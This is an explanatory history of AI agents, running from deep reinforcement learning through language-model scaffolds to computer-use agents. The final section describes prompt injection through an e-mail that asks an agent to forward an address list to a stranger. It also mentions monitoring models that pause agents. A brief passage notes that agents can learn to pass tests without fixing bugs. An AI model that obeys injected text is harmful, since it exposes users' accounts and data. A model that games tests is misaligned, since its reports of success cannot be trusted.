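A reinforcement-learning agent learns from the consequences of its own actions, rather than by imitating its user as Pattie Maes's mail agents did. It acts, receives a number that measures how well things went, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. In the 2010s researchers combined this method with many-layered ("deep") neural networks, and the resulting programs learned to play dozens of video games and to beat the best human players at Go.

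Reinforcement learning needs an agent loop from the start, because the agent's actions produce the examples it learns from. STRIPS, by contrast, could produce a plan without a robot, and Soar could solve puzzles without a camera or an arm. Shakey's users typed in a new goal for each task, but a reinforcement-learning agent gets its goal during training, from the rewards its developers choose, so changing the goal usually means training the agent again.

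### Learning from reward

At each step, the agent observes a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new state *s*′. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the state is roughly what the screen shows, the actions are joystick movements, and the reward is the change in the score. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

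*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a point ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a point now (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Many methods work by estimating *Q*(*s*, *a*), the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew the true values would only have to pick the action with the highest one. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which equates an action's value with its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that follows:

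*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + γ maxₐ′ *Q*\*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins developed in 1989, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ maxₐ′ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old value is 2, the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9 and the best next value is 5. The latest experience gives a new estimate of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the old value moves a tenth of the way there, to 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35. Over many updates, value spreads backwards from a reward to the actions that led to it.

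An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never learn whether another was better. A common remedy is to act at random a small fraction of the time.

### From image labels to joystick moves

For a small problem, an agent can use a table that stores one value for each combination of state and action. A video game has too many possible screens for such a table, so the agent must estimate values for screens it has never seen. By 2012 convolutional neural networks, which detect small visual patterns and combine them into larger ones, had become the leading technique for classifying images. These classifiers take in pixels and return a score for each label.

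*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN (deep Q-network), a network of the kind used to label images, but with one output for each joystick action instead of one for each label. It received the last four frames of the game and estimated the value of every available action. The researchers, who worked at the London company DeepMind, cropped the frames to squares because the image-processing code they reused accepted only square images.

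DQN was harder to train than a classifier. A classifier learns from fixed labels, but DQN's training targets came from its own changing estimates, and its training examples depended on how it was currently playing. If its estimates came to favor moving left, most of its new examples would come from the left of the screen, and the estimates could get stuck or grow without limit. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon had reached a superhuman level at backgammon in the 1990s with a neural network that learned by playing against itself, but early attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers had been less successful.

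Mnih and colleagues' main remedy was a replay memory. DQN stored its most recent million frames and learned from random samples of them, which mixed old situations with new ones. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely without replay. In DeepMind's comparison on Breakout, a version without it scored about 10 points, while the full system scored 317.

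The 2013 version beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. In 2015 DeepMind published a larger test in *Nature*, covering 49 games. It put each result on a scale where random play is 0% and the score of a professional games tester is 100%:

100 × (DQN's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's gain over random play was 1,327% of the tester's. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. It reached at least 75% of the tester's score on 29, and the paper based its claim of "human-level" control on that standard. The standard was modest, since the tester had practised each game for only about two hours, while DQN had trained on the equivalent of 38 days of play.

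DQN scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before earning any points, and only 2.5% on Private Eye. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, trace such failures to random exploration in games with sparse rewards. If a reward requires 20 correct choices in a row, each from four options, random play finds it about once in a trillion attempts, and until then the agent has nothing to learn from. They improved the results by starting DQN from points that human players had reached. OpenAI later trained an agent to score 74,500 on Montezuma's Revenge from one human demonstration. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a system that used a "meta-controller" to manage its learning succeeded on a set of 57 Atari games in 2020.

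DQN used the same design and settings for every game, but each game needed its own network, because a network trained to play Breakout well could not play Pong well.

DQN is a better example of agentization than Shakey in that its core technique already worked as a tool before Mnih and colleagues built an agent around it. But they came from a field that had studied agents for decades, and they started from TD-Gammon's design.

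### What each part of AlphaGo contributed

A typical position in Go allows about 250 moves, too many for the exhaustive search that chess engines use. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. It combined a move-prediction network, self-play and tree search. DeepMind's *Nature* papers on AlphaGo and its successor AlphaGo Zero include tests that partly separate the effects of these three components.

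The move-prediction network learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players. It predicted the player's next move correctly 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier methods. At this stage it was a classifier that output moves instead of image labels, and its training did not reward winning.

Self-play gave the network that goal. A copy of the network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from its wins more likely and those from its losses less likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead. DeepMind used the improved network's games to train a second network, the value network, to estimate who would win from a given position.

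Tree search used both kinds of network to look ahead. The program keeps a tree of possible continuations and repeatedly explores one path through it. At each position on the path, it picks the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* *P*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the move's average result so far, *P*(*a*) is the probability that the prediction network gave it, *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has visited it, *N* is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and *c* sets how much to explore. Suppose *c* is 1 and *N* is 100. Move A has an average result of 0.50, a probability of 0.4 and 60 visits, so it scores 0.50 + 0.4 × 10/61 ≈ 0.57. Move B has an average of 0.45, a probability of 0.3 and 15 visits, so it scores 0.45 + 0.3 × 10/16 ≈ 0.64. The search tries B next, even though A has the higher average. When time runs out, the program plays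 the move with the most visits.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without any human games. A single network produced both the move probabilities **p** and an estimate *v* of the result, and the search helped to train it. Because the search usually chose better moves than the network alone, DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search. Leaving out a term that discourages large weights, the training minimised

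(*z* − *v*)² − Σₐ πₐ log *p*ₐ

where *z* is the game's actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and πₐ is the share of the search's visits that went to move *a*.

Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. DeepMind rated its players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The finished AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone. To measure the effect of self-play, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught player beat it after less than a day of training. Human games had helped the first AlphaGo learn, but AlphaGo Zero showed that they were not necessary.

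AlphaZero, a more general version, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from only the rules and self-play. In a 1,000-game chess match against the leading engine Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its advantage came from choosing which positions to examine.

Like a chess engine, each of these programs could either analyse positions as a tool or play the game itself. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the DeepMind researcher Aja Huang placed its stones on the board, but AlphaGo was still the player because Huang had no say in the moves. DeepMind later published a teaching tool with AlphaGo's evaluations of thousands of opening sequences, and Go players now routinely use similar programs to review their games. Gwern's essay on tool AIs cites AlphaGo as evidence for the advantages of agents, but a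 person who asks such a program for advice on a single position also benefits from its search.

Even when a program only gives advice, that advice reflects the goal it was trained on. AlphaGo learned to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin, so it would give up points to make a narrow win safer. Its training therefore did not prepare it to advise a player who wants to win by as much as possible.

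### Universe and World of Bits

OpenAI considered this kind of mastery too narrow. *Universe* (2016), its post introducing the platform of the same name, pointed out that nobody could explain a different board game to AlphaGo and expect it to play. OpenAI wanted to train a single agent on so many tasks that it could quickly learn unfamiliar ones. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever expected fundamental advances from the platform.

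Universe gave an agent the pixels of a remote computer's screen and let it control the keyboard and mouse. In principle, the agent could use any program written for people. Etzioni and Weld's softbot had also used ordinary commands, but it needed a logical description of each one, which Universe agents did not. The first release had about a thousand environments, including Atari games, Flash games and browser tasks.

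Each environment also needed a reward. Flash games store their scores in too many ways for a program to find them in memory, so OpenAI trained another neural network to read the score off the screen. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games in the first release had a reward.

The clearest success was Pong at four times normal speed. After an hour of training, OpenAI's agent scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored no better than −11. The comparison favoured the agent because people could not keep up with the speed. Reinforcement learning also worked on several racing games. In some browser tasks, the agent rarely found a successful sequence of actions on its own, but it could learn these tasks by copying recordings of people.

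Within about 16 months, OpenAI had replaced Universe with Gym Retro, a collection of older console games. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) acknowledges that the company could not get good results from Universe. The environments could run only in real time and did not wait for the agent to act, and reading the state of a game from the screen was often unreliable. OpenAI had warned in the Universe documentation that an agent could not take "thinking breaks" because the program would keep running.

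These were partly engineering problems, and Gym Retro removed them, but learning new tasks remained difficult. In the contest, algorithms could train on some levels of the Sonic the Hedgehog games and then had about 18 hours on each unseen test level. They scored far below people who had practised for two hours and played each test level for one hour. The best baseline first trained a network on other levels, which nearly doubled its score. Pfau, Nichol and colleagues add in *Gym Retro* that existing algorithms struggled with sparse rewards and with games that required planning more than a few seconds ahead.

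*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) aimed to have agents complete tasks on the web with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Its simpler part, Mini World of Bits, had 80 small web pages in the Universe release. In the easiest tasks, the agent had to click a particular button, and the hardest included replying to a contact in a simulated e-mail program. More realistic tasks, such as searching for a specified flight, used saved copies of websites so that agents would not book real seats.

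The researchers trained agents to copy human demonstrations, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. They judged the results adequate across these tasks but concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large". Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) explain part of this gap in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*. When an agent books a flight or answers an e-mail, one mistake can ruin the whole sequence, so the agent seldom receives a reward and learning stalls. To solve this, they took an outline from each demonstration, such as "click a text box, then type", and let the agent explore only actions that fitted it.

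Later agents did much better on the small pages. *Learning to Navigate the Web* used a form of DQN that reached 100% success on several difficult tasks without demonstrations, partly by practising on easier instructions first. But success on these pages did not make an agent useful on the open web, because they covered so little of what real websites can contain.

### Why text prediction overtook game-playing

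Researchers also tried to produce general agents by training them on many more games. DeepMind (2021) acknowledged that agents trained with reinforcement learning had been unable to adapt to new tasks, and introduced XLand, a simulated world that could generate billions of tasks. By then, a different technique had produced more general abilities. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs when given a few examples.

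The amount of available data probably explains part of this. Text already existed in enormous quantities and could be used for training without a score, while OpenAI had to adapt each Universe game separately and find a way to reward the agent. Text also describes what people do in many different situations. A network that begins with random weights has to discover by trial and error that a button labelled "Reply" answers a message, whereas a language model trained on many explanations of how e-mail works is more likely to make a sensible first attempt.

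Prior training matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds. Raising an agent's success rate from one in a trillion attempts to one in a hundred therefore makes learning practical. The Universe and Retro results had already suggested this, since human demonstrations let agents solve browser tasks that they could not solve by trial and error, and earlier training helped them on new Sonic levels.

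Reinforcement learning then returned as a second stage of training. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT learned from people's rankings of alternative answers. A separate network learned to predict those rankings, and its predictions served as the reward. Each episode ended after the model wrote one answer, so reinforcement learning was improving a tool rather than an agent. Developers later rewarded models for solving math problems correctly and writing working programs, and then for completing long tasks with tools.

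OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, combined the two lines of work. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* reports that the team's codename for the part that operates a computer was "World of Bits 2". Isa Fulford, one of the developers, said a model must be able to complete tasks at a basic level before reinforcement learning begins. Her colleague Casey Chu guessed that training used about 100,000 times as much computing power as in 2017. Both the starting model and the scale of training had changed, so we can't tell from the agent's success how much each contributed.

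Later work outside OpenAI also drew on World of Bits. In reading notes on the paper, Yang (2022) calls it a core inspiration for WebShop, a simulated shop for testing language agents.

The order of events complicates the claim that AI tends toward agents. Deep reinforcement-learning agents learned to act from the start, but they lost the lead to language models, whose initial training involved no actions in the world. Developers then trained language models to act, using methods from the earlier agents.

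David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, still thinks that starting with human text is a mistake. According to Sequoia Capital, which interviewed him for a podcast, he left DeepMind and co-founded Ineffable Intelligence to build an agent that starts with no knowledge and learns science, mathematics and language from experience. He thinks reasoning in human language limits what AI can achieve, and he predicted that strong evidence for his approach would emerge within a year. AlphaGo Zero is a precedent, but Go has fixed rules, a perfect simulator and a clear winner, and most scientific questions have none of these.

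## Agent loops built around language models

A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. To write an answer, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and calls the model again, until the model produces an end marker. This process changes nothing outside the computation, so GPT-3 was a tool rather than an agent. If its answer was a command to delete a file, the file stayed until somebody ran the command.

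A person who asks a chatbot for a command, types it into a terminal and pastes the error message back into the chat is completing an agent loop by hand. A short program can take over that person's part:

```
history ← instructions and task
repeat at most 50 times
    reply ← model(history)
    history ← history + reply
    if reply contains a final answer: stop
    result ← run(parse(reply))      (a command, search or click)
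    history ← history + result
```

The model retains nothing between calls, so the program sends it the history each time. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls the code around the model a "harness"; an older name is "scaffold". *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a more cautious loop for company software that checks every proposed action against a list of policies before running it, and hands the task over if the steps run out. In both versions, the model only writes text, and ordinary code determines whether that text has any effect.

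Neither loop needs the logical descriptions of commands that Etzioni and Weld's softbot required, because a language model has already learned from manuals and examples what many commands do.

### From the command line to the browser

It is unclear exactly when someone first connected GPT-3 to a command line. According to one unconfirmed recollection, someone attempted an autonomous version in June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI opening the model to outside programmers. There is firmer evidence for April 2021, when users of the forum MetaFilter discussed a program that turned a written description of a task into a Linux command (*~> how about a nice game of chess*, 2021).

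A program that only translates a description into a command is still a tool. *Ask a computer! A toy powered by GPT-3 and reckless abandon* (December 2022) describes a program that asked GPT-3 for a script, ran it without checking it, and gave GPT-3 the output so that it could answer the user's question. The program acted once and observed once, in a fixed order. In The Decoder's *AI researchers push GPT-3's boundaries with Python*, the researcher Sergey Karayev also links the model to a Python interpreter, for calculations and stock quotes. Other hobbyists ran the model in a loop. One program told the model to set up a Minecraft server, ran each command it proposed, and put a summary of the result into the next prompt.

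The essay *Building AGI Using Language Models* describes the general method of stating a goal and then asking the model which action would achieve it. This is close to the "master" program Jaan Tallinn described in 2011. The essay also warns that the model probably can't consider everything that might happen next.

OpenAI's own researchers put much more work into training. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the question, the current page and its progress, and had to reply with one of ten commands, such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the quotations.

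GPT-3 had not learned the format of the commands, so people recorded about 6,000 demonstrations for it to imitate. They also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and a second network learned from these comparisons to score new answers. The best version of WebGPT answered each question 64 times and returned the answer with the highest score. Judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning helped less than this repeated sampling and added little when Nakano and colleagues combined the two. But sampling works only where failed attempts do no harm, so it suits a program that reads web pages but not one that makes purchases it can't take back.

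In 2022 Google's SayCan connected a language model to a robot. The model scored each of the robot's skills by how well it suited the instruction, and a second network estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan multiplied the two scores and chose the skill with the highest product. After a spilled drink, the language model might give "pick up a sponge" a high score, but the estimated chance of success would stay low until the robot had found a sponge. The language model was not told whether a skill had worked. A follow-up system, Inner Monologue, gave the model this feedback as text, and *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) credits it as the first closed loop of this kind.

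### A clean knife on a countertop

ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting") lets the model write notes to itself between actions. If *A* is the set of actions the environment accepts and *L* is the set of all possible texts, the model chooses from the larger set

*Â* = *A* ∪ *L*

A text from *L*, which Yao and colleagues call a thought, only adds to the history that the model reads before its next choice. It doesn't change the environment or bring back any information. For their main tests, they gave Google's PaLM a few worked examples in which people had written down their thoughts along with their actions, and did not train the model further.

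One of the tests was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house. In one game the model has to put a clean knife on a countertop, in a kitchen with 25 places to look:

1. It divides the task into finding a knife, cleaning it at the sink and putting it on a countertop.
2. It lists the places where a knife is likely to be and decides to check them in order.
3. It goes to six cabinets, three drawers and the first countertop without seeing a knife.
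4. It sees a knife on the second countertop, notes that it should take it next, and does so.
5. It notes that the knife needs cleaning, goes to the sink and cleans it.
6. It notes that only the last part remains, returns to the first countertop and puts the knife there.

The model was also lucky. Six of the cabinets and drawers were closed, and it walked past all of them without looking inside.

Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from the examples and ran the same game. The model again found the knife and picked it up, but then tried to clean it at a countertop. The game returned a message that nothing had happened. The model went round the three countertops repeating the same useless commands until the run ended.

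The table shows the share of tasks each system completed on ALFWorld and WebShop. WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the program has to buy an item that matches a description.

| System | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71% | 40.0% |
| Actions without thoughts | 45% | 30.1% |
| Imitation learning | 37% | 29.1% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | Not tested | 28.7% |
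| Human experts | Not tested | 59.6% |

The two learned systems had trained on anything from about a thousand demonstrations to 100,000 for each type of task, while ReAct used one or two examples. The ALFWorld figures are for the best of several trials. ReAct averaged 57%, though even its worst trial, at 48%, beat the best trial without thoughts. The imitation learner was a fairly weak baseline. Another group had already done much better by training the small model GPT-2 on 3,553 games, but Yao and colleagues left that result out because the model had trained on all the task types together.

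Letting a language model act did not always improve its answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, PaLM got 29.4% right when it reasoned from memory and 27.4% when it could also search. In a sample of failures, invented facts caused 56% of those without search and none of those with it. But the model with search made more reasoning errors and sometimes got stuck repeating itself. The best result, 35.1%, came from a combination that fell back on reasoning from memory when the search produced no answer in time.

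### The scaffolds of 2023 and 2024

Meta's Toolformer (February 2023) trained a model to decide when to use a tool. The model inserted trial calls to a calculator, a search engine and other services into ordinary text. The researchers kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict by at least a set amount. They then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls. Toolformer lacked a full agent loop because it could not use the result of one call to choose the next.

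AutoGPT and BabyAGI appeared around the end of March 2023 and let the model set its own subtasks. As Cosmos' *Tooling up with Auto-GPT* describes, AutoGPT asked the user to complete the sentence "I want Auto-GPT to:" and submitted the answer to GPT-4. It then repeatedly asked GPT-4 for a plan, a criticism of the plan and a command, such as searching the web or saving a file. BabyAGI kept a to-do list. One call to the model carried out the first task, another added tasks based on the result, and a third reordered the list.

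Reflexion, from the same month, gave the model a memory of its failures. After an unsuccessful attempt, the model wrote an explanation of what had gone wrong, and the program included the explanation in the prompt for the next attempt. Over repeated attempts, Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 ALFWorld games that Yao and colleagues had used. The method requires tasks that the agent can restart, such as games, so it doesn't suit actions that can't be undone, such as sending an e-mail.

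Voyager played Minecraft using programs written by GPT-4. When a program achieved something in the game, such as making a pickaxe, Voyager stored it and could later call it as a single step, similar to how STRIPS reused its plans.

SWE-agent, developed at Princeton University in 2024, improved the commands a language model uses to read and edit code. It showed the model a hundred lines of a file at a time and rejected any edit that introduced a syntax error. Its developers tested it on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems that users had reported in open-source Python software. To solve a problem, the agent has to change the code so that the code passes tests the agent has not seen. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the problems. On a subset of 300, it solved 18%, compared with 11% for the same model using an ordinary command line.

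A few months later, a program called Agentless solved 27% of that subset without an agent loop. It followed a fixed order, first finding the relevant code, then writing several repairs, then testing them. It used a newer model, GPT-4o, so the comparison isn't exact, but in mid-2024 letting the model choose its own steps brought no clear advantage on this benchmark.

### Fifty steps without a fatal mistake

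Few people found lasting uses for AutoGPT or BabyAGI. Both could start a task sensibly, but then strayed from it or repeated themselves. Later in 2023, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found similar limits when it tested whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues gave four simple agents 12 tasks related to these abilities, and the agents completed only the easiest.

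The usual explanation is compounding error, which could already spoil a ten-step task for the software agents of the 1990s. If errors are independent and any error makes the task fail, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the reliability of each step. Over 50 steps, the success rate is about 8% when each step is 95% reliable, 61% at 99%, and 95% at 99.9%. A model that seems dependable in conversation, where the user reads every answer, can therefore fail at most long tasks when it works alone.

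Real agents can notice some of their errors and put them right. If each step goes wrong with probability *e* and the agent repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, the success rate becomes

[1 − *e*(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

An agent that makes errors on 5% of steps and repairs 80% of those errors succeeds at 61% of 50-step tasks, the same as an agent that makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs none. If the first agent repairs 98% of its errors, it succeeds at 95% of the tasks. The formula leaves out the extra steps that repairs take.

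The formula also assumes that one mistake does not make another more likely. With language models it often does, because the mistake stays in the history and the model tends to continue the pattern. In the failed ALFWorld game, the first wrong command left the kitchen unchanged, so the model failed mainly because it couldn't recover. It could still have completed the task by walking to the sink.

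Compounding error is a plausible explanation for AutoGPT's failure, but it remains unproven without measured error rates. GPT-4 could also process only a limited amount of text at once, so programs had to shorten or drop parts of a long history.

### Training the model to run the loop

Yao and colleagues had found an early sign that training could succeed where prompting failed. With smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct prompting gave the worst results of the four methods they tried on HotpotQA. After they trained these versions on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, the 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the trained 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the full 540-billion model.

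Such training only imitates successful runs. Between 2024 and 2026 the leading developers turned to reinforcement learning on whole tasks, in which an episode could include hundreds of tool calls instead of a single answer. OpenAI trained its o3 model, released in April 2025, to decide when to use a tool as well as how to use it.

Companies publish few details of this training, but a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2024 shows the principle. For a programming task, it would work like this:

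1. The developers put the model in an isolated copy of a software project that contains a bug.
2. The model makes a group of separate attempts, each a complete run of the agent loop.
3. A program runs the project's tests and gives each attempt a reward *r*ᵢ, for example 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
4. Training makes the model's choices in an attempt more likely if its reward was above the group's average, and less likely if it was below.

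The size of the adjustment depends on

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the task. Universe's agents had the same problem in some browser tasks.

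This training directly rewards recovering from mistakes. A model that runs a wrong command, reads the error message and tries something else gets full reward if the tests pass in the end. Ordinary text probably teaches this less well, since people usually publish the finished program and not the failed attempts. However, the reward is only as good as the tests, and a model can learn to pass them without fixing the bug.

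With such training, the model itself learns to act in a loop, so its behavior as an agent no longer comes only from the code around it. The model still needs a program to run its commands.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

Researchers can test what the scaffold contributes by keeping it fixed and changing the model, or by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) did both on ALFWorld in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They ran the standard ReAct prompt on four models, then altered the examples in the prompt. One version moved all the thoughts to the beginning, another replaced them with a stock phrase that gave no information about the task, and a third added two failed commands to each example. The table shows the percentage of games solved.

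| Model | Standard ReAct | Thoughts first | Empty thoughts | Failed commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 53.3 |

With the standard prompt, the best and worst models scored 33 points apart. Changing only the prompt shifted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude Opus by up to 27 points each, so the scaffold mattered nearly as much as the model. A scaffold that worked well for one model could work poorly for another. GPT-4 came last with the standard prompt but second when the prompt included the failed commands.

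Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the content of the thoughts nor their place between the actions explains ReAct's success. The results for the three OpenAI models broadly support this, but Claude Opus lost almost half its successes when the thoughts were empty. Their stronger finding is that success fell sharply when the examples showed a different type of task, even though the actions were largely the same. Models shown how to move one object could fail to move two. Verma and colleagues regarded examples with failed commands as weaker guidance, yet these more than doubled GPT-4's score, possibly because they showed the model how to carry on after an error.

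These models are old, and the model accounts for more of the performance in later results. In 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, about a hundred lines of Python that give the model only a command line. They used it to run many models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. GPT-4o, from 2024, solved a little over a fifth of them, while Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, solved about 65%. The models differ in size, data and training for tool use, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

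The benchmark has since lost much of its value. An audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined the 138 problems that models failed most often and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Seeing problems in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a small difference between two models' scores means very little. In September the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

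### How long a task an agent can finish

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records how long skilled people need for each task, has the model attempt them all, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the estimated chance of success is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. It describes the difficulty of the task in human working time and not how long the agent runs.

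METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with 50% reliability. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, the UK AI Security Institute calculated a longer doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, which requires 80% reliability.

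By then the agents were becoming too capable for the tests to measure reliably. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above that length. In June it published an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider it robust.

An agent with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. If fatal errors came at a constant rate throughout a task, as in the simple version of compounding error, its chance of success would be 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's horizon. It would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. The real lengths are probably shorter. When METR first measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, its 80% horizon was about a quarter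 of its 50% horizon, compared with about a third under a constant error rate.

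## Agents that operate a computer

METR's tasks are mostly software work, which suits language models because code, commands and error messages are all text. But much office work happens in programs that people control by looking at a screen and clicking. A computer-use agent operates these programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. Its core technique is a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images.

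Without the loop, such a model is a tool that can read a screenshot of a form and output the text for a person to type in each box.

### From screenshot to click

Anthropic's first version, from October 2024, did not come with a computer. As Willison (2024) explains in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, the developer provides one and sends the model text and screenshots of its current state. One cycle goes roughly like this:

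1. A program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, along with the task and a record of earlier steps.
2. The model works out what the screen shows and returns an action, such as a click at the point 300 pixels from the left and 540 from the top.
3. The program moves the pointer there and clicks.
4. After a pause of a few seconds, which gives the page time to respond, the program takes a new screenshot.

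The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or needs the user, or until it reaches a step limit.

An agent that operates a computer chooses from a short list of actions. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of computer tasks, uses little more than moving the mouse, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and pressing key combinations. It adds three signals for the model to send: wait, task finished and task impossible.

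Suppose an agent has to copy a customer's new address from an e-mail into a web form. The form has boxes for the street, town and postcode, a menu of countries and a "Save" button. If nothing goes wrong, the job takes about a dozen cycles. The agent reads the e-mail, switches to the form, clicks in the street box, types the street, clicks in the next box and so on. It then saves the form and checks that the page confirms the change.

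To click in the street box, the model has to work out the box's two coordinates from a screenshot. If it is off by the height of one line, the street ends up in the box for the town. Xie and colleagues found that the models of early 2024 struggled to give precise coordinates. Later models are much better at this. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding elements in screenshots of professional software, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The next screenshot shows where the text went, so an agent that checks its work can correct a bad click.

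A page can also change between the screenshot and the click. If a banner loads at the top while the model is choosing its next action, everything below moves down and the click lands in the wrong place. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor to Xie and colleagues' benchmark, includes a travel-booking page with a pop-up that keeps moving. People close it easily, but the model sees the close button in a screenshot, and the pop-up has moved by the time the click arrives. OpenAI's Universe agents had a similar problem, because their games kept running while the agents chose their actions.

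In longer tasks, the agent may lose track of what it is doing. Another task in *OSWorld 2.0* is to submit a travel expense claim. The agent has to read the company's rules, find receipts in an e-mail account, match them with bank charges, look up employee details in an old report and respond to a new e-mail that arrives while it is working. Claude Opus 4.7 carried much of this information from one program to another, but the claim it submitted had some details of the daily allowances and attachments wrong.

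Finally, the model may mistake text on the screen for an instruction. If the customer's e-mail ends with a request to forward the whole address list to a stranger, the agent should treat the request as part of the e-mail, not its task. But the model receives both as input and has to learn from training which to obey. Security researchers call this kind of attack a prompt injection. OpenAI reported in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) that its model recognised all but one of the injections in an early internal test. The company also used a second model to watch the screen and pause the agent if something looked suspicious. A single missed injection can still do serious harm if the agent is logged in to the user's accounts.

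### The screen or a programming interface

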